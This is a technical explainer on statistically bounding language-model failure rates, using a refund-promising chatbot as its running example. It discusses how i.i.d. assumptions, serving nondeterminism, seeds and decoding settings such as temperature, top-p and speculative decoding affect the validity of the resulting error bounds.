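# Sampling temperature, serving nondeterminism and model updates in the statistical verification of language models

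## What does statistical verification assume about the model it samples?

Statistical verification estimates how often a system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. Engineers use it on circuits, nuclear plant protection software and other systems too large to analyse exhaustively, and researchers have recently applied it to large language models. It does not require access to the system's internals. Given enough runs, a short formula converts the count into a bound on the true failure rate and gives the probability that the bound is wrong.

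The usual derivations of the formula, however, assume that the runs are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution. Neither assumption is obviously true when a company serves a language model to thousands of customers from shared machines and occasionally updates it. How a violation affects the result depends on where the derivation uses the assumption.

### How a language model produces an answer

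A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named the softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. For two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving software conventionally picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. A model's decoding settings include temperature and truncation rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

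The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws an end marker or hits a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). Tokens within one answer depend heavily on each other, which is not a problem because statistical verification needs independence only between whole answers.

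Since every answer has a definite probability, one could in principle list all the answers and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. This is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^600 answers of 128 tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability, and checks the pruned tree with a conventional verification program. The result is exact for the pruned tree, but if each step keeps 90% of the probability, only about 35% remains after ten tokens, and the pruning can easily remove a rare event. The method also needs the token probabilities, which customers using another company's model may not be able to see, whereas sampling needs only the answers.

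### From single runs to a verdict

Statistical model checking replaces the exhaustive calculation with a sample of runs. (Here "model" means a description of any system under test, not a language model.) In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) define the task as deciding whether the probability that a system's run satisfies a given property is at least some threshold θ. Each finished run counts as 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 if it violates it.

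Suppose a shop uses a language model for its customer-service chat and is worried about one prompt, in which a customer asks for a refund on an item outside the return period. The shop requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to this prompt promise an unauthorised refund. A run is one complete answer. Let Xᵢ = 1 if answer i contains such a promise and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of such a promise. The threshold θ for good behaviour is 0.999, but failures are easier to work with, so the requirement is p < 0.001.

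Statistical verification requires a way to score the model's answers. Nazeri and colleagues allow the scorer to be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and require only that it map each answer to 0 or 1. If the scorer is a language model on a shared server, every doubt about the runs also applies to the scores.

Asking a model each question only once can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. Some of that rise could come from errors by the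 automatic scorer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same scorer, so a false-alarm rate that high looks unlikely.

A verdict based on a sample can pass a model that breaks the requirement or fail one that meets it. The shop chooses in advance the error probability δ that it will tolerate, here 0.05.

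### Independence and stationarity

Independence means the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of another. Formally, the probability of any sequence of outcomes is the product of the probabilities of the separate outcomes. Stationarity means the distribution of runs does not change over time, so p is the same for the first answer in the test, the last, and the answers customers get next month. Statisticians call runs that meet both conditions "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.

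Work on language models mostly takes the i.i.d. condition as given. Nazeri and colleagues assume it for repeated answers to one prompt. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language-model applications, draws i.i.d. prompts from a chosen distribution and computes an interval from the number of good answers. In that setup, the assessor can ensure that the prompts are drawn independently, but cannot control what happens on the provider's machines after a prompt arrives.

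*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is unusually explicit about what must stay fixed. Its certificate covers a judge that monitors a language model, and it requires the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution to stay the same between certification and deployment. Decoding matters because p is a property of a model together with its settings. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures, they got no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, though four is a small count.

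Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use greedy decoding to remove the random draw of tokens. They treat the answer as a fixed function of the prompt, so only the choice of prompt is random. Their targets include the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which a fixed answer is an empirical assumption about how the provider runs its servers.

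### The zero-failure bound

Say the shop collects n answers and finds no promised refund among them. Let pᵢ be the failure probability on run i. Then

P(no failures) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The first equality uses independence, and the second uses a constant probability. If p were 0.001 or more, the chance of a clean record would be at most 0.999ⁿ. Keeping that chance at or below 0.05 requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the shop needs 2,995 clean runs. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which allots half the error to the other side and raises the number to 3,688.) *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes equal failure probability on all runs as a simple approach and adopts the resulting binomial distribution "for convenience". If the probabilities differ, the product is still at most (1 − average pᵢ)ⁿ, so the bound still holds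 for the average failure rate during the test.

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the 95% here means that software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being good. A good model can also fail the test. One that promises a refund in 1 of 2,000 answers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure.

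Independence carries far more of the weight than the tidy formula suggests. Salako and Zhao use a process with two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The process is stationary whatever λ is, so it isolates the effect of dependence. The probability of n clean runs is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ = x, the runs are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1, it equals 1 − x for any n, because the system either always fails or never fails, and runs after the first add no information. For the shop, with x = 0.001 and 2,995 runs, the chance of a false pass is 5% if the runs are independent, 22% at λ = 0.5, and 99.9% if they are completely dependent. The 22% is the same as for an independent model with half the failure rate.

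Salako and Zhao grant that it can be reasonable to assume independence when demands on the software are rare and its state resets between them, but a busy server does not meet these conditions very well.

### The Hoeffding bound

If the shop wants an estimate of the rate and not just a pass, it can use an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Let p̂ be the observed share of failures and p̄ the average of the pᵢ. For any s > 0, the derivation runs:

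P(p̂ − p̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s Σ(Xᵢ − pᵢ))]

= exp(−snε) · Π E[exp(s(Xᵢ − pᵢ))]

≤ exp(−snε + ns²/8)

The first line is Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a positive quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean. The second splits the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, and this is where independence enters. The third needs only that every Xᵢ lie between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4ε makes the right-hand side exp(−2nε²), and allowing for errors in both directions doubles it. Requiring 2·exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ gives

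n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) give a figure of 18,445 runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*.

The derivation doesn't require the pᵢ to be equal. Budde and colleagues also mention that Hoeffding's inequality covers variables that are independent but not identically distributed. The shop assumes stationarity later, when it treats the average over its test as the rate its next customer will face.

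An error of 0.01 is too large for the refund requirement because it is ten times the permitted rate. Hoeffding's bound would need 1,844,440 runs to reduce the error to 0.001. Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding for probabilities and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution exactly and needs at most 9,701 runs for ε = 0.01. However, the derivation of Clopper–Pearson assumes that the probability p is the same for every run, an assumption Hoeffding's bound does not need.

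### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the shop checks the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough. The standard one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The shop picks two rates on either side of its threshold, say 0.0005 and 0.0015, and accepts either verdict if the true rate lies between them (the indifference region). After each run, it divides the probability of the answers so far if p = 0.0015 by their probability if p = 0.0005. Each promised refund multiplies this ratio by 3, and each clean answer multiplies it by 0.9985/0.9995, slightly less than 1. With 5% error allowed on each side, the shop fails the model when the ratio reaches 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

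A model that gives no refunds passes after 2,942 answers, and one that gives three in its first 354 answers fails. Wald showed that, with these limits for passing and failing, the probabilities of failing a good model and passing a bad one add up to at most 10%. Multiplying the factors for successive answers assumes that the answers are independent, and using the same two factors throughout assumes that the probability of a refund stays constant.

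Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after each run, and stopping when it is narrow enough, is not a valid substitute. Budde and colleagues explain that the estimate and the width of its interval are correlated, so sampling is more likely to stop at some wrong answers, and true coverage can drop below the stated level. They found that only two of the ten tools that offered sequential estimation of probabilities used a sound method by default. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) later used one of the other eight, MultiVeStA, to compare a population of simulated agents with a variant in which a language model ran one of them. Both analyses stopped after 20 runs at a stated confidence of 95%, which is therefore only nominal. Stopping early is understandable given the running times. The 20 runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, and at the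 slower pace 18,445 runs would take 95 days.

### No unresolved choices

Legay and Delahaye add that the statistical approach works only for purely probabilistic systems, without any nondeterminism. In formal verification, nondeterminism means a choice to which nobody has assigned a probability, such as a switch that an unknown person may set either way for unknown reasons. A coin toss is random rather than nondeterministic in this sense, because its outcomes have probabilities. Engineers who work with language models often use the word more broadly, for any variation in output.

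The shop's provider might run two copies of the model, one that promises refunds in 1 of 2,000 answers and another that does so in 1 of 200. If the shop does not know what decides which copy replies, there is no single p to estimate. The sample reflects the routing in force during the test, and a different routing next week would give a different rate. Legay and Delahaye warn of this problem, that simulation cannot tell apart the distributions it is drawing from.

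One can assign probabilities to the open choices. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues resolved every open choice in their test systems uniformly at random. This gives a well-defined number, but it describes a system in which the options at each choice are equally likely. That is harmless for a benchmark, but the shop would need a reason to think its provider's routing picks among its options with equal probability.

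### Properties of more than one run

The refund requirement applies to single runs, so a person can read one answer and say whether it is a failure. The shop may also want two customers who send the same complaint, and differ only in their names, to be refused equally often. No single answer can violate this second requirement, because it is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) introduced a formal language for such requirements, which can express that the probability of eventually reaching some outcome is the same from any two starting states. In the paper's small example, one state reaches the outcome with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 and the other with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2. Both equal 0.44, so the property holds even though the routes differ.

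Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) define nearly the same thing for language models in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They require every relevant behaviour (the advice given, the assumptions, the tone) to be about equally likely under two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail irrelevant to the request.

Some hyperproperties concern two runs jointly, and their definitions treat those runs as independent. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour interpret a formula over several runs by multiplying the transition probabilities of separate copies of the system. Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, likewise use independent runs to define the probability that two wandering robots collide.

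Sampling can never establish exact equality, because the difference may be too small for the sample to show. A test therefore needs a tolerance, and *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) builds one into a version of Wald's test. A small tolerance requires many samples. To estimate the difference between the two customers' refusal rates to within 0.01, the shop could estimate each rate to within 0.005 and allow each estimate half of the 5% chance of error. By Hoeffding's bound, this takes 87,641 answers per customer.

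## What kind of random process is a deployed language model?

With its weights, prompt and decoding settings fixed, a language model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a process that moves in steps through a set of states, where the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. A model behind a company's endpoint (the network address where it receives requests) has further inputs that its users neither choose nor see. How those inputs vary determines whether the shop's 2,995 answers count as 2,995 independent runs.

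### The chain of token prefixes

The state of the chain is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus whatever part of the answer exists so far. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) defines each move as adding one token, with the probability that the softmax gives to that token. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, and the prefix contains all of them, so the next move depends only on the current state.

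Sampling at any fixed temperature T gives a Markov chain over prefixes, because the logits for each prefix then determine a single set of next-token probabilities that add up to 1. The same is true with truncation rules such as top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A different temperature gives a different chain over the same prefixes.

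Suppose the shop's model begins its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. A refund promise follows 0.1% of the "Sorry" openings and 20% of the "Sure" openings. The probability of a refund promise is therefore p = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209. Halving the temperature squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If each step is a choice between two tokens, p falls to about 0.0007.

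Spieker and colleagues point out that a single backward pass is enough, because every move lengthens the prefix and the chain can never return to an earlier state. They built these chains for a small model that plans manufacturing steps and has a vocabulary of only 53 tokens. Their program prunes unlikely branches but adds up the probability it discards, so it can report an interval that must contain the true value. One version of the model scored 100% on its test set, but it assigned over 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never produces.

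Another version of the chain accounts for the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) drop the oldest token whenever the window is full, which makes the number of states finite and lets the chain revisit them. They prove that this chain converges to a single long-run distribution, called the stationary distribution, whatever the prompt. In a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, the chain had not converged after a million steps.

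A stationary distribution describes one endless answer after very many tokens. The error bounds require a different kind of stationarity, in which separate answers, each starting again from the prompt, have the same distribution. Every run of the ideal chain starts in the same state and uses fresh random draws, so the runs are independent and identically distributed and meet this requirement automatically.

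Checking a simple requirement like the shop's doesn't require the Markov property. Legay and Delahaye explain that statistical model checking needs it only for nested requirements, which contain one probability inside another, such as a requirement that at least 99% of answers never reach a point from which a refund promise has a probability above 10%. Checking this means estimating the inner probability from a given prefix. That estimate makes sense only if the prefix holds everything that affects the rest of the answer, which isn't the case on a shared server.

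### The output of a deployed model

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, describe a served model with an equation:

y = F(x, s; M, D, C; B)

The output y depends on the prompt x, the seed s that starts the random number generator, and four other variables, M, D, C and B. M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, which covers the serving software, the graphics processors and the way the model is split across them. C is a set of fixed choices among kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic (the paper calls it T, which is used for temperature here). B is the serving state, which includes the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them and how much of its prompt the server has already cached. If several replicas of the model share the traffic, B also includes which replica answers. Temperature and truncation rules are sent with the request,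 so they can count as part of x.

F itself contains no randomness. The same six arguments always give the same output, so all the randomness comes from how the arguments arise.

A server is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y. Standard serving software lacks this property because it picks kernels to suit the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. To measure the effect, Xin and colleagues used SGLang, a widely used serving program, and gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding at three levels of load. The text of the answer changed with the load on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final numerical answer changed on only 33 and 16 problems, respectively.

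Some of those changes turned wrong answers into right ones and others did the reverse, and each model's accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points across the three loads. That variation is negligible for a mathematics score, but it would be three times the 0.1% failure rate that the shop allows.

A customer of a hosted model sets the prompt and usually the temperature, though the provider may add instructions to the prompt. Some providers accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal (2026) caution in *The Token Not Taken* that these providers may promise only best-effort repeatability. The customer picks the model by name, but a name does not always identify a fixed set of weights. The customer does not set or see D, C or B. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at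 temperature zero, and hosted endpoints in general do not guarantee determinism. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can control all six arguments.

### Seeds and pseudo-random numbers

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the intentional randomness of sampling from the implementation randomness of the serving system. In the equation above, intentional randomness enters through s and implementation randomness through B.

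Intentional randomness usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose piece contains the generator's next number. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the number 0.45 selects the third token. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and seed compute the same probabilities, receive the same number and pick the same token. Their prefixes and generator states then match at the next step too, so by induction their whole answers match.

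The induction fails if the serving state shifts the probabilities. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between two tokens from 0.6000 to 0.6001. The sampled token changes only if the random number falls between those two values, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. With a shift of that size at every step, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of changing somewhere.

Xin and colleagues tested this on three models by generating 512 answers per model from fixed seeds at temperature 1. With their system, every answer stayed bitwise identical when the batch or cache contents changed. With SGLang's own deterministic mode, seeded answers changed in all 20 test conditions in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, so other users' decoding settings could affect the result.

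A repeatable seed helps an engineer reproduce a failure, but reusing it adds no new information to a sample. If the shop sends the same request 2,995 times with one seed to a batch-invariant server, it gets the same answer every time. The runs are completely dependent, so the shop needs a new seed for each one. Anyone who knew those seeds could still compute the answers in advance, whereas true sampling would take its random numbers from a physical source such as electrical noise. In practice, this difference matters only if the generator is defective or seeds repeat. A customer who sends no seed has to rely on the server to use a different one each time.

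### Three readings of the serving state

Nobody designed B to behave like a random number, so the shop has to decide how to model it.

The most convenient assumption is that each request gets a new serving state, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The process is then a mixture of chains, one for each serving state, and p is the average of their failure rates. If the provider sends each request to one of the two replicas described earlier with equal probability, then p = (0.0005 + 0.005)/2 = 0.00275, and the shop's runs are independent.

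Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, treat the noise in a server's nominally greedy answers as though it came from sampling at a small positive temperature on a perfect machine. They call the average of this equivalent temperature over all serving conditions the "background temperature". To estimate it for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, they ran a small open reference model 32 times on each of 200 questions at a range of temperatures and recorded how often its answers matched one another. The estimate is the temperature at which the reference model's answers vary about as much as gpt-4.1-nano's do at temperature zero.

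Messina and Scotta assume that querying a remote server repeatedly over a long period gives a representative sample of its serving conditions. This may be enough to estimate an average, but an average doesn't show how quickly conditions change. A server that is noisy on every second request has the same background temperature as one that is noisy every second month, but only the first produces runs that are close to independent.

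If serving conditions last longer than one request, B is a persistent hidden state and the runs are correlated. Suppose the provider tosses its coin once and sends the shop's entire test to the same replica. The better replica has a 22% chance of producing 2,995 clean answers and the worse one has almost no chance, so the overall chance of a clean record is 11%. If the provider tossed the coin again for each request, the chance would be 0.03%, although the average failure rate is 0.00275 in both cases.

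The shop's own test can create some of this dependence. The server may cache the prompt after the first request, and cache hits can alter the arithmetic, so later answers may come from a slightly different chain. Requests that the shop sends in parallel may also share batches.

A more cautious shop would assign no probabilities to B. The model is then a Markov decision process, which offers several actions in each state, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is a rule that picks the action, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that fixing a policy turns the process back into an ordinary Markov chain. Here the actions are the possible serving states, and the provider's software and other customers determine the policy. Without knowing the policy, the shop can only give a range for p, from the lowest value that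 any policy produces to the highest. With the two replicas, that range is 0.0005 to 0.005. It includes the permitted rate of 0.001, so the shop cannot conclude whether p is within the limit.

The failure rate can fall outside the range set by the separate serving states, because servers regroup requests into new batches between tokens and the state can therefore change partway through a response. For example, the model might open with "Sure" 10% of the time in state 1 and then promise a refund in 1% of those cases, while in state 2 it opens with "Sure" 1% of the time and then promises a refund in 10% of those cases. Each state alone gives p = 0.001. Switching from state 1 to state 2 after the first word gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and switching the other way gives 0.0001. Real rounding differences are much smaller than this, but testing each state separately may still miss the worst case.

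The three assumptions require different evidence, and looking at answers one at a time cannot separate them. For every prefix, one can average the next-token probabilities over the serving states that might have led there. These averages define a single ordinary chain with exactly the same distribution of answers as the mixture. The evidence has to come from comparing runs:

- Fresh random draws leave no pattern in the order of the failures, and the failure rate is the same at all hours and on all connections.
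- A persistent state makes failures cluster, and makes answers from the same minute or the same connection more alike than answers from different days.
- If the rate moves between periods by more than sampling error allows, and no schedule or measured load predicts the movement, the shop has no good basis for assigning probabilities.

Different parts of B probably call for different assumptions. The mix of requests from the provider's other customers changes from moment to moment, so treating it as a random draw seems reasonable if the shop tests during the hours when its own customers write. Load and the choice of replica can stay the same for much longer. A decision by the provider to route traffic differently next month isn't a draw from any distribution the shop could estimate.

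### Agents

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses its output to trigger actions, such as database queries. Suppose the shop replaces its chat model with an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. Hydari and Iqbal use nearly the same example. They describe the agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment, including the clock and the order database. In each round, the model writes text, the program parses it into an action, a tool returns a result, and the program updates the state.

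Small differences between tokens can matter more when a model chooses an action than when it chats. In Hydari and Iqbal's invented numbers, the model chooses at temperature 1 between looking up the order (63.7%), passing the case to a human (20.2%), asking a question (14.2%) and denying the request (1.9%). The model would therefore refuse about one customer in 50 outright because of a single random draw.

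The agent is still a Markov chain if its state includes everything that affects the next step, but the state must now include a database that other people can change. The database and the agent's memory also carry information from one run to the next. If the first test run refunds an order, the second run finds the order already refunded and may behave differently. The shop can restore the database before each run, and Hydari and Iqbal also suggest using recorded or simulated tool results. This removes the dependence between runs, but the estimate then applies to the restored copy, and the live database may contain orders that cause more mistakes.

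Hydari and Iqbal's typology sorts an agent's variability into layers: token sampling, model serving, prompt assembly, parsing and control, tool responses, and the business outcome that results from the others. A seed controls only the token sampling. These sources of variability can undermine an error bound in three ways. The test runs may have a different distribution from the answers that customers get (wrong distribution), one run's result may help predict another's (dependence), or the distribution may change during or after the test (drift).

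| Source of variation | Where it enters | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature or truncation rule differs between test and use | x | Wrong distribution |
| Documents or instructions in the prompt differ between test and use | x | Wrong distribution |
| Many runs share one seed | s | Dependence |
| Other customers' requests, changing from request to request | B | Wrong distribution if the test meets unusual traffic, otherwise nothing |
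| Replica, load or cache contents that last for many requests | B | Dependence |
| New hardware, serving software or kernel choices | D, C | Drift |
| New model weights | M | Drift |
| Retries, timeouts and parsing rules that the test bypasses | Agent program | Wrong distribution |
| Memory or database entries from earlier runs | Agent state | Dependence |
| Changes in live data and outside tools | Environment | Drift |

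## How do temperature and other decoding settings change the result?

A sample of answers measures a model under one set of decoding settings, and the verdict applies only to that combination. Suppose the shop's model reaches a point in every answer where it must pick one of three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 0, and the third token begins an unauthorised refund promise. At T = 1 the probability of that token is

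1 / (e⁵ + e³ + 1) ≈ 0.0059

At T = 0.5 the softmax doubles every logit, and the probability falls to

1 / (e¹⁰ + e⁶ + 1) ≈ 0.000045

The shop's limit of 0.001 therefore fails at the first setting and holds at the second. The verdict flips at about T = 0.73.

If a company tests a model at T = 0.5 but deploys it at T = 1, its bound is valid but applies only to the tested setting, which its customers never use. The company could not detect this problem from the test results. The model has about an 87% chance of producing 2,995 clean answers at T = 0.5, but only about a 1 in 50 million chance at T = 1.

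### How quickly a probability changes with temperature

Write β for 1/T, so that a higher β means a lower temperature. The log of a token's probability is

ln P(i) = βzᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ)

Differentiating the last term with respect to β gives Σⱼ zⱼP(j), the mean logit z̄, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. Hence

d ln P(i) / dβ = zᵢ − z̄

In the example, the mean logit at T = 1 is 4.73. The derivative is +0.27 for the first token and −4.73 for the third, so raising T from 1 to 1.01 makes the refund token about 5% more likely and barely affects the first. Temperature has the largest proportional effect on unlikely tokens, which is inconvenient for safety testing because failures are usually unlikely.

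For a whole answer, the differences zᵢ − z̄ over its tokens sum to S. Many different answers may violate a property, so the derivative of its log failure probability with respect to 1/T is the average of S over the failing answers, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can record the logits and estimate this average from the failures already in the sample. If the average were −8 at T = 1, for example, lowering the temperature to 0.9 would cut the failure rate to roughly 40% of its original value. This calculation is accurate only for small temperature changes, because S also changes with temperature.

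The derivative can also change sign, so a failure rate need not rise or fall steadily with T. If we replace the third token with 100 nonsense tokens that each have a logit of 0, and the second token (logit 3) begins the refund promise, the second token's probability is 1.8% at T = 0.5, 7.5% at T = 1 and 3.8% at T = 2. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the first token, and at high temperatures it mostly picks nonsense tokens. The probability peaks where the mean logit equals 3, which here is at almost exactly T = 1.

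With a limit of 5%, this model would pass at temperatures of 0.5 and 2 and fail in between. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point in the text.

A similar hump is therefore likely for any failure that requires coherent text, such as usable instructions for something dangerous. Testing only the two ends of a temperature range does not bound the failure rate in the middle. To cover five chosen temperatures with an overall error probability of 5%, the shop could allow 1% for each, which takes 4,603 clean answers per temperature and 23,015 in total. It still could not be certain about the temperatures in between.

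### Truncation rules

Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Top-k with k = 2 removes the third token of the original example at every temperature, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Top-p depends on temperature, as the example shows with a limit of 0.95:

| Settings | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
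| T = 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000045 |
| T = 0.5, top-p 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.0059 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| T = 2 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| T = 2, top-p 0.95 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |

At T = 0.5, the first token's probability exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p keeps only that token and decoding is greedy. At T = 2, the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.943, so top-p also keeps the third, the refund token. The refund token's probability jumps from 0 to 0.05 as T rises past about 1.89, and a derivative computed on either side of the jump can't predict it.

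Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, it removes the refund token at T = 1, where that token is 0.007 times as likely as the top token, and keeps it at T = 2, where the ratio is 0.082.

All these figures are for software that applies the temperature before it truncates. If the software truncates first, top-p at 0.95 removes the refund token at every temperature. The same temperature and top-p values in a request can therefore produce different distributions on different serving software.

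Default settings can also change the result. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, lists a default top-p of 0.999 and top-k as off. That top-p can discard up to 0.001 of the probability at each token, which equals the shop's whole permitted failure rate. In the example, it keeps the refund token at T = 1 and removes it at T = 0.5.

Truncation can make a failure impossible rather than just rare, although no finite sample could establish that it is impossible. However, truncation removes a token only where that token is unlikely, and the same token may be the most likely one after a different opening.

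Gross and colleagues keep their tree small with pruning that resembles top-p. They send the discarded probability to a separate end state and do not rescale the rest, to stay close to the model's own probabilities. A server using top-p would rescale, which gives different numbers. Their result therefore describes the untruncated model, with a gap for the discarded probability, rather than the model that the server's customers would get.

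### Penalties and constrained output

A repetition penalty, which is meant to improve style, lowers the logits of tokens that already appear in the text. One common version divides their positive logits by a fixed factor. If the first token in the example begins a refusal and the model has already used it once, a penalty of 1.25 lowers its logit from 5 to 4. This raises the probability of the refund token from 0.0059 to 0.013, which more than doubles the failure rate.

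The size of the effect depends on an arbitrary constant shared by all the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged, but dividing the logit of 15 by 1.25 would then lower it by 3 instead of 1, and the refund token's probability would reach 0.035.

Constrained output forces an answer into a required format, such as a form with fixed fields. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the shop's form allows only "approve" or "deny", and the unconstrained model's output would be a question 98% of the time, "deny" 1.9% and "approve" 0.1%. Ruling out the question raises the probability of "approve" to 5%.

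Sampling free text and discarding the malformed answers gives a different distribution from constrained output. Suppose the model opens with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that 1% of the continuations after A fit the required form, while all the continuations after B fit it. Among the well-formed answers in a free sample, about 8% open with A. With constrained output, the software allows both openings and then forces the continuation to fit, so 90% open with A. The shop therefore has to test with the same form that its customers' requests will use.

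### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by using a smaller draft model to propose the next few tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities for all the proposed tokens in one pass. If the draft model gives token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the software accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement token y with probability proportional to max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

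This procedure preserves the large model's distribution exactly. Accepted guesses produce token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)). Replacements produce it with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), because the overall chance of a rejection equals the sum of these differences over all tokens. The two probabilities add up to p(x), the large model's probability for x.

For instance, a draft model that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0 never proposes the refund token. But the software rejects 7.4% of the draft model's proposals and replaces 7.9% of those with the refund token, so the token's overall probability is still 0.0059.

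The guarantee depends on two conditions:

- p(x) must be the probability after temperature and truncation. If the server compares guesses with the raw probabilities while the customer has asked for T = 0.5, the customer gets answers at T = 1.
- The software must follow the acceptance rule exactly. A faster variant might accept any guess to which the large model gives at least 10%. With the same draft model, every guess would then pass, and the refund token would never appear. A draft model that split its guesses evenly between the first two tokens would raise the second from 12% to 50%.

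Even the exact method changes the order of the arithmetic and the use of random numbers, so the same seed may give a different answer with it than without it. This does not matter for a failure rate, which depends on the distribution of answers and not on which answer a particular seed gives.

### Temperature in a fully analysed model

Spieker and colleagues studied a manufacturing planner small enough that these effects can be calculated instead of estimated from samples. The model takes six features of a part, such as its geometry and surface finish, and generates a sequence of operations. The researchers used eight versions of it, trained on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible parts, and built a chain of prefixes for every part in each version's test set, 37,554 chains in all.

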